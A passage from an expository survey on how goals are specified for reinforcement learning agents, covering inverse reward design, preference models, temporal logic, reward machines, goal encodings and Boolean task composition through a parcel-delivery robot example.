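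The results count strongly against the idea that people naturally design rewards for a maximiser, although the learners were virtual, with no wishes of their own, and ten short training days may not be enough for a person to work out why a dog is pacing. A machine that learns from untrained teachers should probably not treat their praise as a reward to maximise. One alternative is to have the machine maximise only immediate feedback. This prevents loops but, as Ho and colleagues note, also prevents the machine from applying what it has learned to later actions.

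Punishment seems to work in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to be as effective as a harmful one. Like the dog experiments, this finding concerns what people expect of a learner, not how well the learner learns.

### A stated reward as evidence

A written reward function can also be read as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues start from the observation that designers write rewards with particular environments in mind. The robot assumes that the designer picked a reward function because it led to good behaviour in those environments. It then asks which intended rewards would make that choice likely:

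P(intended | stated) ∝ P(stated | intended) × P(intended).

The first factor on the right is larger when the behaviour that the stated reward produced in the design environment scores higher under the intended reward.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for the office and does not mention the lab. Under hypothesis A, she does not mind the lab, and under hypothesis B, she intended a penalty of 1 for it. The robot initially considers the two equally likely and assumes she chose between writing this penalty and writing none.

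If she designed the reward for a building without a lab, both versions would have produced the same trip. She was equally likely to write either version under either hypothesis, so the robot learns nothing from her silence about the lab, and the probability of B stays at 0.5. In the five-room building, the lab route is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.4 on average and the hall route is worth 0.81, so the robot avoids the lab even though the stated reward permits it.

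Now suppose she designed the reward for the five-room building. Without the penalty, the robot would have taken the lab route, which is worth −0.1 under B. With the penalty, it would have taken the hall route, which is worth 0.81. If the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to five times the value of the behaviour it produces, she would leave out the penalty with probability 0.01 under B and 0.61 under A. The probability of B therefore falls to about 0.02, the lab route is worth 0.88 on average, and the robot takes it. The same reward function leads to different behaviour depending on which building she designed it for.

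Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar case, in which the designer's map had grass, dirt and targets, but the robot later met lava, which the stated reward did not cover. A robot that took the reward literally was liable to cross the lava, while one that inferred the possible intended rewards and planned cautiously, giving weight to the worst case among them, tended to avoid it. The method only works if the robot can represent what the designer left out. If its hypotheses do not distinguish the lab from other rooms, it cannot infer that she might mind the lab.

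Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer chose the reward for the behaviour it would produce in a maximiser, which the dog trainers did not do. If a teacher praises every move to the stairs, a maximiser will pace to get more praise, and someone applying the method could conclude that the teacher wants pacing.

### How experts write rewards and how people compare behaviour

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched reinforcement learning practitioners design rewards. The practitioners typically considered each state and action separately and gave it a number for how good it seemed, much as the people hired online to train a cartoon dog had done. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of these numbers over time, so numbers that look reasonable one by one can specify the wrong task. The practitioners also adjusted their rewards until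 a particular algorithm performed well, and the resulting rewards did not always suit other algorithms or settings. A reward function tuned in this way reflects the weaknesses of one algorithm as well as the goal.

Instead of writing rewards, many developers now ask people to compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the choices, usually assuming that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. One clip might show the parcel robot moving from the hall to the stairs, and another might show it moving from the hall back to the dock. Neither move earns a reward, so on this assumption people should have no preference. But most would surely choose the first, because it brings the parcel closer to the office.

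*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the value lost compared with the best behaviour. Going to the stairs loses nothing, and going back to the dock loses 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.17. In a small driving game, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the reward functions learned using regret led to better behaviour.

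A program that makes the usual assumption about such labels mistakes the negative of each move's regret for its reward. This number is 0 for the best move and negative for the others. Potential-based shaping gives the same numbers when the potential of each state is its best achievable value, so the mistake preserves the policy ordering if the program learns the numbers accurately. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues found that the confusion does little harm once the program handles the ends of trips correctly. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same if every reward is too high by the same amount, but this error matters when trips end.

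Researchers can also try to make people's labels fit the preference model that the program assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the quantities that the model uses, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the model, and none was intended to change what people wanted the agent to achieve.

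## Goals over time in temporal logic and reward machines

A Markov reward function cannot express the corridor task because the right way back depends on which way the robot went out. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such a condition directly because it adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The trajectory constraints in PDDL3 come from LTL. Reward machines keep rewards but add a small memory of what the agent has done so far.

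### The syntax and meaning of a temporal formula

An LTL formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the office". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use whole transitions as basic statements. Each consists of a state, an action and the next state, so a formula can also refer to what the robot does. The designer combines these statements using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

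- ○φ ("next φ") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step;
- ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true at a step if φ is true then or at some later step;
- □φ ("always φ") is true at a step if φ is true then and at every later step;
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

A formula is true of a whole trajectory if it is true at the first step. The parcel robot's goal, "eventually office and always not lab", is written ◇office ∧ □¬lab.

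Suppose that trajectories never end, so the robot either waits in the office after delivering the parcel or goes somewhere else.

| Trajectory | ◇office | □¬lab | ◇office ∧ □¬lab | ¬lab U office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab route, then wait in the office | True | False | False | False |
| Hall route, then wait in the office | True | True | True | True |
| Wait at the dock | False | True | False | False |
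| Hall route, then back to the dock through the lab | True | False | False | True |

A robot that delivers the parcel by the hall and then goes home through the lab satisfies ¬lab U office but violates ◇office ∧ □¬lab. A designer who wants to protect the parcel from something in the lab probably means the first formula, while one who wants to protect the lab from the robot means the second.

The meaning of a formula is the set of trajectories that satisfy it. The set for a conjunction contains the trajectories that belong to the sets for both conjuncts, so this semantics is compositional.

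When chance is involved, Subramani and colleagues rank policies by the probability that they satisfy the formula, but the probabilities of two formulas do not determine the probability of their conjunction. Suppose a robot goes from the dock to the lab or the hall with equal probability. Under the first policy, the robot continues to the office from the lab but stops for good in the hall. Under the second, it stops for good in the lab but continues to the office from the hall. Both policies satisfy ◇office and □¬lab with probability 0.5 each, but the probability of satisfying the conjunction is 0 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second.

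### Trajectories that end

On a finite trajectory, "always" and "eventually" cover only the steps that remain, and ○φ is false at the last step because nothing follows it. Two goals that differ on an infinite trajectory can therefore be equivalent on a finite one. For example, □◇dock means the robot keeps coming back to the dock, and ◇□dock means it eventually settles there. A robot that alternates between the dock and the hall forever satisfies only □◇dock. If the trajectory ends, both formulas are true exactly when the robot finishes at the dock.

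Whether a trajectory ends also affects what an observer can learn. Someone watching the robot can confirm ◇office once it enters the office and refute □¬lab once it enters the lab. If the trajectory is endless, however, the observer can never confirm □¬lab, because the robot might still enter the lab later.

### Misreading a formula

The English phrase "eventually office and always not lab" has a second reading, ◇(office ∧ □¬lab), which means that at some point the robot is in the office and from then on stays out of the lab. This is true of the lab route, because the robot has already left the lab when it reaches the office. The position of "not" also matters. The formula ¬◇lab means that the robot never enters the lab, but ◇¬lab means only that it is outside the lab at some point, which is true of every trip from the dock.

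Specialists make such slips too. To express the corridor task in LTL, Subramani and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

(east → ○west) ∧ (west → ○east),

and explain that it is true of the acceptable policies because each corridor is always followed by the other. But the formula contains no "always", so it only concerns the first two moves. Their explanation fits the same formula with □ in front. The omission does not affect their proof, which compares four deterministic policies that all repeat their first two moves forever. It would matter for a robot that tosses a coin at every door. This robot satisfies the formula as written with probability 0.5, but satisfies the version with □ with probability 0.

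### A reward machine for the delivery

A reward machine is an automaton that moves between a few states of its own as the agent acts, and pays rewards that depend on which of them it is in. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, in which the machine stops;
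- δᵤ gives the next machine state, depending on the current one and on which events have just happened;
- δᵣ gives each machine state in U a reward function for the agent's steps.

A separate labelling function L lists the events that happen when the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′. In state u, the machine outputs the reward δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) and moves to state δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the events, and returns a number instead of a function.

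A simple machine for the parcel robot has three states: under way, delivered and failed. It starts in "under way", and the other two are terminal.

| Machine state | What the robot does | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Enters the lab | Failed | 0 |
| Under way | Enters the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Under way | Anything else | Under way | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the hall route is worth 0.81, and waiting and the lab route are both worth 0. Delivering the parcel without entering the lab is worth more than 0 however long the detour is, so the designer doesn't have to choose a lab penalty to suit the building.

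She has the same difficulty as before if she prefers a delivery through the lab to no delivery. Suppose she adds a machine state for a robot that has been in the lab but has not yet delivered the parcel, and gives a reward of 0.5 for a delivery from that state. The lab route is then worth 0.45, which is less than 0.81 but more than the 0.39 that a ten-move detour is worth.

The machine stops at delivery, so it matches ¬lab U office. To discourage the robot from entering the lab afterwards, the designer could let the machine keep running in "delivered" and give a reward of 0.1 at every step there, starting with the delivery itself. If the robot never enters the lab, the discounted sum of these rewards at the time of delivery is 1. If it enters the lab after collecting 50 of them, the sum is 0.995. The formula ◇office ∧ □¬lab is false in the second case, but the discounted reward is only 0.005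 lower.

### Making the reward Markov again

Suppose the robot enters the lab, turns back to the dock and then takes the hall route. Its last move, from the stairs to the office, is the same as that of a robot that has never been in the lab, but the three-state machine gives one robot a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. A reward function that depends only on the latest step in the building would have to give both robots the same reward.

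The reward becomes Markov if the state includes the machine's state as well as the room. Moving to the office from (stairs, under way) gives a reward of 1, and the same move from (stairs, failed) gives 0. The current pair and the robot's action also determine the next pair, or its probability if chance is involved, so nothing else about the past is needed. The five rooms and three machine states give 15 pairs, some of which never occur. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy has the same expected discounted reward in this enlarged process as it does with the machine running alongside the original one. Ordinary learning algorithms and dynamic programming therefore work again, provided the robot bases its choices on both the machine's state and its location. Baier and McIlraith did the same for planning by adding an automaton's states to the planning problem as new facts.

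A reward machine can also express the corridor task. It needs a starting state and one state for each corridor, to record which one the robot used last, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches. With γ = 0.9, the two acceptable policies each have a value of 9 and the two unacceptable ones have a value of 0.

Reward machines can only distinguish between histories that regular expressions can distinguish. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequences, alternatives and repetitions, and they are as powerful as automata with finitely many states. A reward machine can reward the tenth delivery by using a different state for each number of deliveries so far. But it cannot express the goal "never visit the lab more often than the office", because the difference between the two counts has no upper limit and the machine has only finitely many states.

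### What an agent gains from seeing the machine

Most reinforcement learning agents can query a reward function but not inspect how it works. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward anyway, so the agent might as well be able to see that program. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations. The reward machine for this task has one state for before the robot has coffee and another for afterwards.

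Suppose the robot enters the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner discovers only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. A learner with the reward machine can also calculate what reward the same step would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee, and learn from both cases. After each real step, the method generates one such experience for every non-terminal machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning, a standard method, still converges to an optimal policy when trained this way if it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

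Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine, such as getting coffee, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This can be very fast, but it may settle on a worse route. The policy for getting coffee takes the agent to the nearest coffee station, even if a slightly more distant one is much closer to the office. As with the rat and its cheeses, combining the best behaviour for each part does not produce the best behaviour for the whole.

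Toro Icarte and colleagues mention programs that translate other formal languages into reward machines, or learn the machines from data and demonstrations, so designers do not have to write them by hand. Such programs could help when people convey goals by comparing clips. Subramani and colleagues observe that most systems that learn rewards from people assume a Markov reward, because the learned model assigns a number to a single transition. Such a system cannot learn the corridor task, however many comparisons people make.

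### Learning from finite experience

An agent that does not know its environment can only estimate how likely each policy is to satisfy a formula. A common standard for learning algorithms is to be *probably approximately correct*. For a temporal formula, this means the algorithm very probably finds a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. It must do so within a number of steps that depends on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

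*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that algorithms can meet this standard for all formulas with a finite horizon and no others. A formula has a finite horizon if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true, as with "reach the office within three moves". The formulas ◇office, □¬lab, their conjunction and ¬lab U office all have infinite horizons.

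An infinite horizon is a problem, for example, when a robot has to choose one of two parking spots and then stay out of the lab forever. One spot is level. The other slopes slightly, so at each step the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the lab. Over an infinite trajectory, the robot satisfies □¬lab with probability 1 if it parks in the level spot and with probability 0 if it parks in the sloping one.

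If the robot tries each spot for a thousand steps, it has only about a 0.1% chance of discovering the slope. If it doesn't, the two spots look the same and it has to guess. More trials would help with this slope, but for any limit on the number of trials, there is a gentler slope that the robot would probably miss.

A mistake of this kind barely lowers the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for rolling into the lab, the sloping spot is worse by only about 0.00001, so a robot that picks it is still approximately correct. The same is true if the robot only has to stay out of the lab for the next 100 steps, because the sloping spot then fails with probability 0.0001.

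The 2021 paper divides the ways around this result into choosing a more tractable objective and accepting a weaker guarantee. A deadline makes the parcel robot's goal learnable but also changes it, because a delivery on move 31 fails if the limit is 30. Alternatively, if the designer knew that any slope would move the robot at least one time in a hundred, the chance of missing a slope in 500 trials would be less than 1%. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so it does not rule out learning under such assumptions.

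### Ordering 17 goal languages

Subramani and colleagues compare LTL and reward machines with 15 other ways of stating goals. For a goal language X and an environment E, let Ord_X(E) be the set of policy orderings that expressions of X can produce in E. X is at least as expressive as Y if

Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every finite environment E.

In other words, in every environment, X can express every policy ordering that Y can. The policies may choose actions at random but cannot depend on the past. Subramani and colleagues determine whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of the 17 languages.

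| What the designer specifies | Languages | Among the others, includes |
|---|---|---|
| An ordering of all policies | 1 | All of them |
| An ordering of lotteries over trajectories, or an equivalent | 3 | A number for each lottery |
| A number for each policy | 1 | A number for each lottery |
| A number for each lottery over trajectories, or an equivalent | 3 | A number for each trajectory; the next two rows after that |
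| A number for each trajectory, which is then averaged, or an equivalent | 3 | Reward machines, LTL, long-run average reward |
| Markov reward, plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | 1 | Markov reward |
| Any function of a policy's value under a Markov reward | 1 | Markov reward |
| A reward machine | 1 | Markov reward |
| An LTL formula | 1 | None |
| Long-run average reward per step | 1 | None |
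| A Markov reward with a discount factor | 1 | None |

Each language can express everything that the languages it includes can express. Neither of the two rows just below the top includes the other. Assigning a number to each policy can distinguish policies that differ only in what they prescribe in rooms the robot never reaches, which an ordering of lotteries cannot do. Conversely, some lexicographic orderings of lotteries do not correspond to any assignment of numbers.

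Five languages lower down can each express an ordering that the other four cannot: reward machines, LTL, long-run average reward, Markov reward with the extra term, and functions of a policy's value. For example, a function of the value can count a policy as acceptable if it delivers the parcel at least half the time, and rank all acceptable policies equally. An average over trajectories cannot do this, because if delivering the parcel raises a trajectory's score, a policy that delivers more often has a higher average.

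Some of the equivalences rely on features that no practical system could use. One language gives the agent several reward functions and applies a function to their values. To match a language that assigns a number to every lottery, it needs a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes 125 for a building with five rooms and five actions. The proof that a single reward can distinguish all trajectories by their totals needs numbers of unlimited precision and, for the same building, uses a discount factor below 1/125. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that none of the languages at the top are tractable in general.

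Allowing policies that depend on the past would also change the diagram. Two such policies can have the same average visit counts for every state and action but visit them in different orders. A reward machine can reward these policies differently, but an ordering of visit counts must rank them equally. For policies that ignore the past, orderings of visit counts can express everything a reward machine can.

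The definition also lets the designer write a new expression for every environment, so it does not capture a practical advantage of LTL. The formula ◇office ∧ □¬lab keeps its intended meaning in a building where avoiding the lab takes a ten-move detour, whereas a designer using rewards might have to increase the penalty for entering the lab.

### An ordering that temporal logic can express and Markov reward cannot

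Subramani and colleagues use a two-state environment in one of their proofs. In a parcel robot version, the robot can either wait at the dock or enter the lab, where it will be locked in for good. Each policy gives the robot a probability α of entering the lab at each step. The formula is □¬lab, meaning that the robot is never in the lab. For comparison, a Markov reward function gives 1 for each step that the robot begins at the dock, with γ = 0.9.

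| α | Probability of satisfying □¬lab | Value under the Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If α is greater than 0, however small, a robot that keeps taking the risk forever is certain to end up in the lab. The formula therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 above all others and ranks the others equally.

No Markov reward with a discount factor below 1 can produce this ordering. As α approaches 0, the robot probably stays at the dock for so long that discounting makes all later rewards negligible, so the policy's value approaches the value of always waiting. If every policy with α above 0 has the same value, always waiting must have that value too. The same argument applies to reward machines, because they also discount rewards and have only finitely many states.

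This proof depends more on the discount factor than on the Markov property. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 for entering the lab gives a total of 0 when α is 0 and −1 for every other α, which matches the formula's ordering. Subramani and colleagues assume a constant discount factor below 1, whereas Bowling and colleagues allow it to vary and to equal 1.

A designer probably wouldn't want this ordering either. Under the formula, a robot with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the lab at each step is as bad as one that walks straight in. If every available policy carries at least some fixed risk at each step, all of them satisfy □¬lab with probability 0, and the formula gives the robot no reason to be careful. A similar jump in probability makes the formula hard to learn, since the sloping parking spot was almost indistinguishable from the level one but had the opposite probability of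 success.

### An ordering that Markov reward can express and temporal logic cannot

Suppose the designer ranks the hall route above waiting, and waiting above the lab route. If nothing in the building is random and each policy is deterministic, each policy produces a single trajectory, and a formula is either true or false of it. No single formula can produce this ranking, because it would have to be false of waiting to rank the hall route above it, and true of waiting to rank it above the lab route. The Markov reward with a lab penalty of 1 does produce it, since the hall route is worth 0.81, waiting 0 and the lab route −0.10.

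In the original proof, the environment has one state and three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A single formula can sort the deterministic policies in this environment into at most two groups. Several formulas with different weights could rank more than two groups, as preferences do in PDDL3, but weighted formulas are a different goal language.

### Checking Abel and Ho's table

Abel and Ho include a table that compares the expressivity of several goal languages with that of Markov reward, and they mark most of the alternatives as more expressive.

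| Goal language | Abel and Ho's entry | By the policy orderings it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | More expressive; can express time and regular expressions | Neither includes the other |
| Average reward | More expressive | Neither includes the other |
| Constrained reward | More expressive | More expressive |
| Lexicographic reward | More expressive | More expressive |
| Satisficing, as a threshold on value | More expressive | Neither includes the other |

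The temporal logic entry cites Toro Icarte and colleagues and is correct for the reward machines they describe. A machine with one state expresses an ordinary Markov reward, while larger machines can also express the corridor task and other patterns that regular expressions capture. An LTL formula lacks the numerical rewards that let a machine rank several policies.

Unlike discounted reward, average reward can express the ordering that □¬lab produces. But if the robot waits in the office forever after its delivery, both delivery routes get the same average reward, because the first few moves don't affect an average over endless time. Average reward therefore suits a robot that makes deliveries all day better than one that makes a single delivery.

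The entries for constrained and lexicographic goals are justified, because both kinds of goal include Markov reward as a special case and also permit orderings that violate the continuity or independence axiom. A constrained goal reduces to Markov reward when every policy meets the constraint, and a lexicographic goal does so when the highest priority never distinguishes between policies. A satisficing goal accepts any policy whose value reaches a threshold. No Markov reward can make all the accepted policies equally good in every environment, but a threshold by itself sorts policies into only two groups, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

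Part of the disagreement comes from what the two papers mean by expressivity. Abel and Ho mostly identify the meaning of a goal with a policy ordering, but the theorem they discuss concerns sets of acceptable policies, which divide policies into only two groups. If nothing in the environment is random, a designer using temporal logic can take each acceptable deterministic policy, write "at every step, the robot does what this policy prescribes", and join these formulas with "or". The combined formula is true of every acceptable policy and false of every unacceptable one, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy produce the same trajectory. A Markov reward cannot separate such a pair from the starting state either, and it also fails on the corridor task. Abel and Ho are therefore right that temporal logic is more expressive than Markov reward for sets of acceptable policies in such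 environments. However, a formula written this way may simply list the acceptable behaviour, so the designer would have to know what the robot should do before she could write it.

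## Goals as learned encodings, and how learned tasks combine

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent learns one policy for many goals. The policy returns an action given the current state and a vector, a list of numbers that represents the goal. The parcel robot might receive (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for "go to the office" and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) for "go to the lab", with one position for each room. A neural network can also produce the vector by compressing a photograph of the destination or a sentence that describes it. Researchers call such a vector an encoding, or embedding, of the goal.

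### What gives a vector its meaning

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is the encoding and R is a goal-achievement function, which measures the agent's progress. They include R because the encoding alone does not determine the goal. The vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) means "go to the office" if R is 1 in the office and 0 elsewhere, and "stay out of the office" if those values are swapped.

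Colas and colleagues hold that the policy also gives a goal meaning. The achievement function defines what the world is like once the agent has achieved the goal, and the policy defines what the agent has to do to get there. A goal can have a clear formal meaning under the achievement function even when the agent's behaviour is unpredictable. Suppose R rewards the robot for being in any room that has a 1 in the vector. Then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) means "go to the lab or the office", but a policy that has only ever received vectors with a single 1 might do anything.

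### Encoding a goal by its distances

When goals are photographs or readings from dozens of sensors, most of the detail is irrelevant to reaching them. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets two requirements for a good encoding. It should contain enough information for an optimal policy (sufficiency) and leave out anything that makes no difference to reaching the goal, such as the lighting in a photograph (noise invariance).

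A dual goal representation encodes a goal as its distance from every state. If actions have fixed effects, the distance is the number of moves on the shortest path from that state to the goal. Each row of this table encodes one goal for the parcel robot.

| Goal | From dock | From hall | From stairs | From lab | From office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lab | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
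| Office | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that knows where the doors lead can use a row to reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring room with the smallest number. Park and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state and this encoding. They also prove that two observations of the same situation have the same encoding, as long as no observation could come from two different situations. For example, two photographs of the office in different light produce the same row, because the distances between the office and the other rooms are the same in both.

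Using the office's row of distances, the robot at the dock moves into the lab. The encoding is sufficient for reaching a state as quickly as possible, but no row of distances represents the goal "reach the office without entering the lab".

A real robot has too many states to list, and the distances are not known in advance. Park and colleagues therefore train one network to turn the current state into a vector and another to do the same for the goal, so that the dot product of the two vectors approximates the value of heading for that goal. They keep the goal's vector as its encoding and train a separate policy on it.

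They tested this on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots learn from a fixed set of recordings. On 13 tasks without camera images, agents with the dual encoding averaged a 41% success rate, compared with 34% for agents given the goal in its original form and 35% for the best of four other learned encodings. The effect varied by task, with success at moving two cubes rising from 35% to 60% and success at dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot falling from 47% to 31%.

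With camera images, the dual encoding was best or joint best on five of seven tasks. On the other two, both button puzzles, every learned encoding failed completely, although agents that received the goal image itself succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. The encodings probably failed because a separate goal encoding prevents the network from processing the current and goal images together, as it normally does. When Park and colleagues made the network process the original images separately, its success rate also fell to zero.

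In another experiment, agents had to reach a given pattern of lights in a puzzle where pressing a light's button switches that light and its neighbours. The encoding listed the goal pattern's exact distances from 64 random patterns. These distances identified every pattern uniquely, so they contained the same information as the pattern itself, but agents that used them learned faster and solved the puzzle more often than agents given the pattern. Two encodings can therefore pick out the same goals and still differ in how easy they are to learn from.

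### Keeping the value and losing the action

For long tasks, designers often split an agent into a planner, which chooses subgoals, and a controller, which takes the actions. The planner passes the controller an encoding of the next subgoal. In HIQL, one such method, the encoding comes from a network trained to predict values, and it may depend on the current state as well as the goal.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* that such an encoding can lose information the controller needs. Suppose the encoding is just the distance from the robot's current room to its goal. The value of a goal depends only on this distance, so the encoding preserves every value exactly. But the hall and the lab are both one move from the dock, so a controller that receives "1" there cannot tell which door to take.

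Write S for the state, G for the goal, Z for the encoding, V for the best achievable value and A for the best action. Hyeon and colleagues define two properties:

- Z is *value-sufficient* if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0;
- Z is *action-sufficient* if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

Here I(A; G | S, Z) is the amount by which learning the goal would reduce uncertainty about the best action for someone who already knows the state and the encoding. At the dock, if the encoding is 1 and the hall and the lab are equally likely, learning the goal would settle a fifty-fifty choice between two doors, so the encoding has lost one bit. Hyeon and colleagues prove that a controller's expected error, measured as a divergence from the optimal policy, is the sum of this loss and a second part, and better training can remove only the second part.

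This does not contradict the sufficiency theorem for dual encodings, because a dual encoding contains the distances from all rooms, and the rows for the hall and the lab differ. Hyeon and colleagues object to such encodings on other grounds. They prove that an encoding that depends only on the goal and preserves its value from every state must distinguish every goal from every other, so it cannot leave out irrelevant detail. Their proof assumes that the agent has reached a goal only when state and goal are identical, which makes two photographs of the office two different goals. In Park and colleagues' noise theorem, the robot instead succeeds if it is in the situation that the photograph shows. How much detail the encoding must keep therefore depends on the achievement function.

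Hyeon and colleagues compared the two kinds of sufficiency on a four-by-four grid with two movable cubes, which was small enough to calculate everything exactly. Across many encodings, success depended much more on action sufficiency than on value sufficiency. An encoding that kept only the directions to the goal tended to succeed even though it lost the distances, but one that kept only the value could not distinguish between goals that were equally far away.

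Their remedy is to train the encoding together with the controller, on the task of predicting good actions. They prove that if the prediction error is close to the lowest possible, the encoding is close to action-sufficient. On OGBench, replacing the value-based encoding had these effects on success rates:

| Task | Encoding trained on values | Encoding trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
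| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |

The comparison used HIQL's encoding rather than the dual one. A simpler method without a planner still did best on two cubes, with 69% success. Giving the controller the complete subgoal loses no information, but success on three cubes was only 23% because the planner has to predict every irrelevant detail. A useful encoding must therefore be easy for the planner to predict as well as informative enough for the controller, and action sufficiency guarantees only that it is informative enough.

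### And, or and not for tasks

A good encoding of each room still leaves open what the robot should do with "the lab or the office". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, define "and", "or" and "not" for whole tasks, and show how an agent can solve the combined task with no further learning. They assume that:

- all tasks share the same states and actions, and each action always has the same effect;
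- rewards are not discounted;
- the tasks differ only in their rewards for finishing in each of a fixed set of end states;
- this final reward takes one of two values, a high one for end states that the task accepts and a low one for the others.

If two tasks have rewards r₁ and r₂, their "or" has the reward max(r₁, r₂) and their "and" has the reward min(r₁, r₂). At end states, "not" turns a reward r into r_high + r_low − r, which swaps r_high and r_low.

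Suppose the robot can stop in any room. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and stopping gives 2 in an accepted room and 0 elsewhere. Task A accepts the hall and the office, and task B accepts the lab and the office, so "A and B" accepts only the office. Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards, which gives 2 for stopping in the office and 1 for stopping in the hall or the lab. If the office were more than ten moves further away than the hall, a robot maximising this average would stop in the hall, although task B does not accept it.

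An ordinary value function does not contain enough information to combine tasks exactly. For task A, the value of the dock is 1.9, which comes from stopping in the hall and contains no information about the office. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use an *extended value function*, which has a separate value for each end state the robot might aim for. During learning, the robot gets a large penalty whenever it finishes in an end state it wasn't aiming for. The extended values from the dock are as follows.

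| Task | Stop in dock | Stop in hall | Stop in stairs | Stop in lab | Stop in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| A or B | 0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Not A | 2 | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

In each column, the row for "A and B" contains the smaller of the values for A and B, and the row for "A or B" contains the larger. The robot then heads for the end state with the highest value in the row. The result is exact because the best route to a given end state is the same in every task. Two tasks' values for that end state can therefore differ only in the final reward, so combining the values has the same effect as combining the rewards and learning again.

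This avoids the mistake of averaging the best behaviours for two goals, because the robot combines what it knows about every possible ending instead of two finished routes. But it solves the cheese example only if the states are detailed enough. If an end state records only the cheese where the rat stops, the big cheese satisfies both tasks, and combining them with "and" sends the rat only to that cheese. If the state also records which cheeses the rat has eaten, only end states in which it has eaten all three satisfy both tasks.

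*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that a task in this algebra amounts to the set of end states it accepts. "Or" is the union of two sets, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is every end state outside a set. Tasks therefore have the same kind of meaning as goal conditions in classical planning. In the Sussman anomaly, combining good plans for two conditions did not produce a good plan for both. An agent with extended value functions would avoid this problem, but only because it has already learned how to reach every end state, including the finished tower.

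The same proof shows that most of the original training is unnecessary. An agent needs to learn the extended values for only two tasks, one that accepts every end state and one that accepts none. For any other task, it can take the values of accepted end states from the first and the values of the rest from the second. In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's experiments, learning additional tasks did not improve the agents' final performance.

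### How well the combinations work

In the 2020 experiments, an agent in a grid with four rooms learned two tasks: reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then solve all 16 tasks that can be built from those two with "and", "or" and "not". For the task "neither top nor left", it went to the bottom-right room, which is not a goal in either original task. In a version with 40 possible goals, seven learned tasks were enough, while an earlier method that could only handle "or" needed 40. Each extended value function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one. In a video game, an agent that had learned from images to collect blue objects and to collect squares could, without further training, collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

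Nangue Tasse and colleagues also broke their own assumptions, for example by making some moves slip in a random direction. Most combined policies remained optimal or nearly so. Chance can do more damage than these tests suggest, though. Suppose the robot has to choose between three lifts and cannot try again:

| Lift | Chance of hall | Chance of lab | Chance of stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80% | 0 | 20% |
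| Green | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| Blue | 50% | 50% | 0 |

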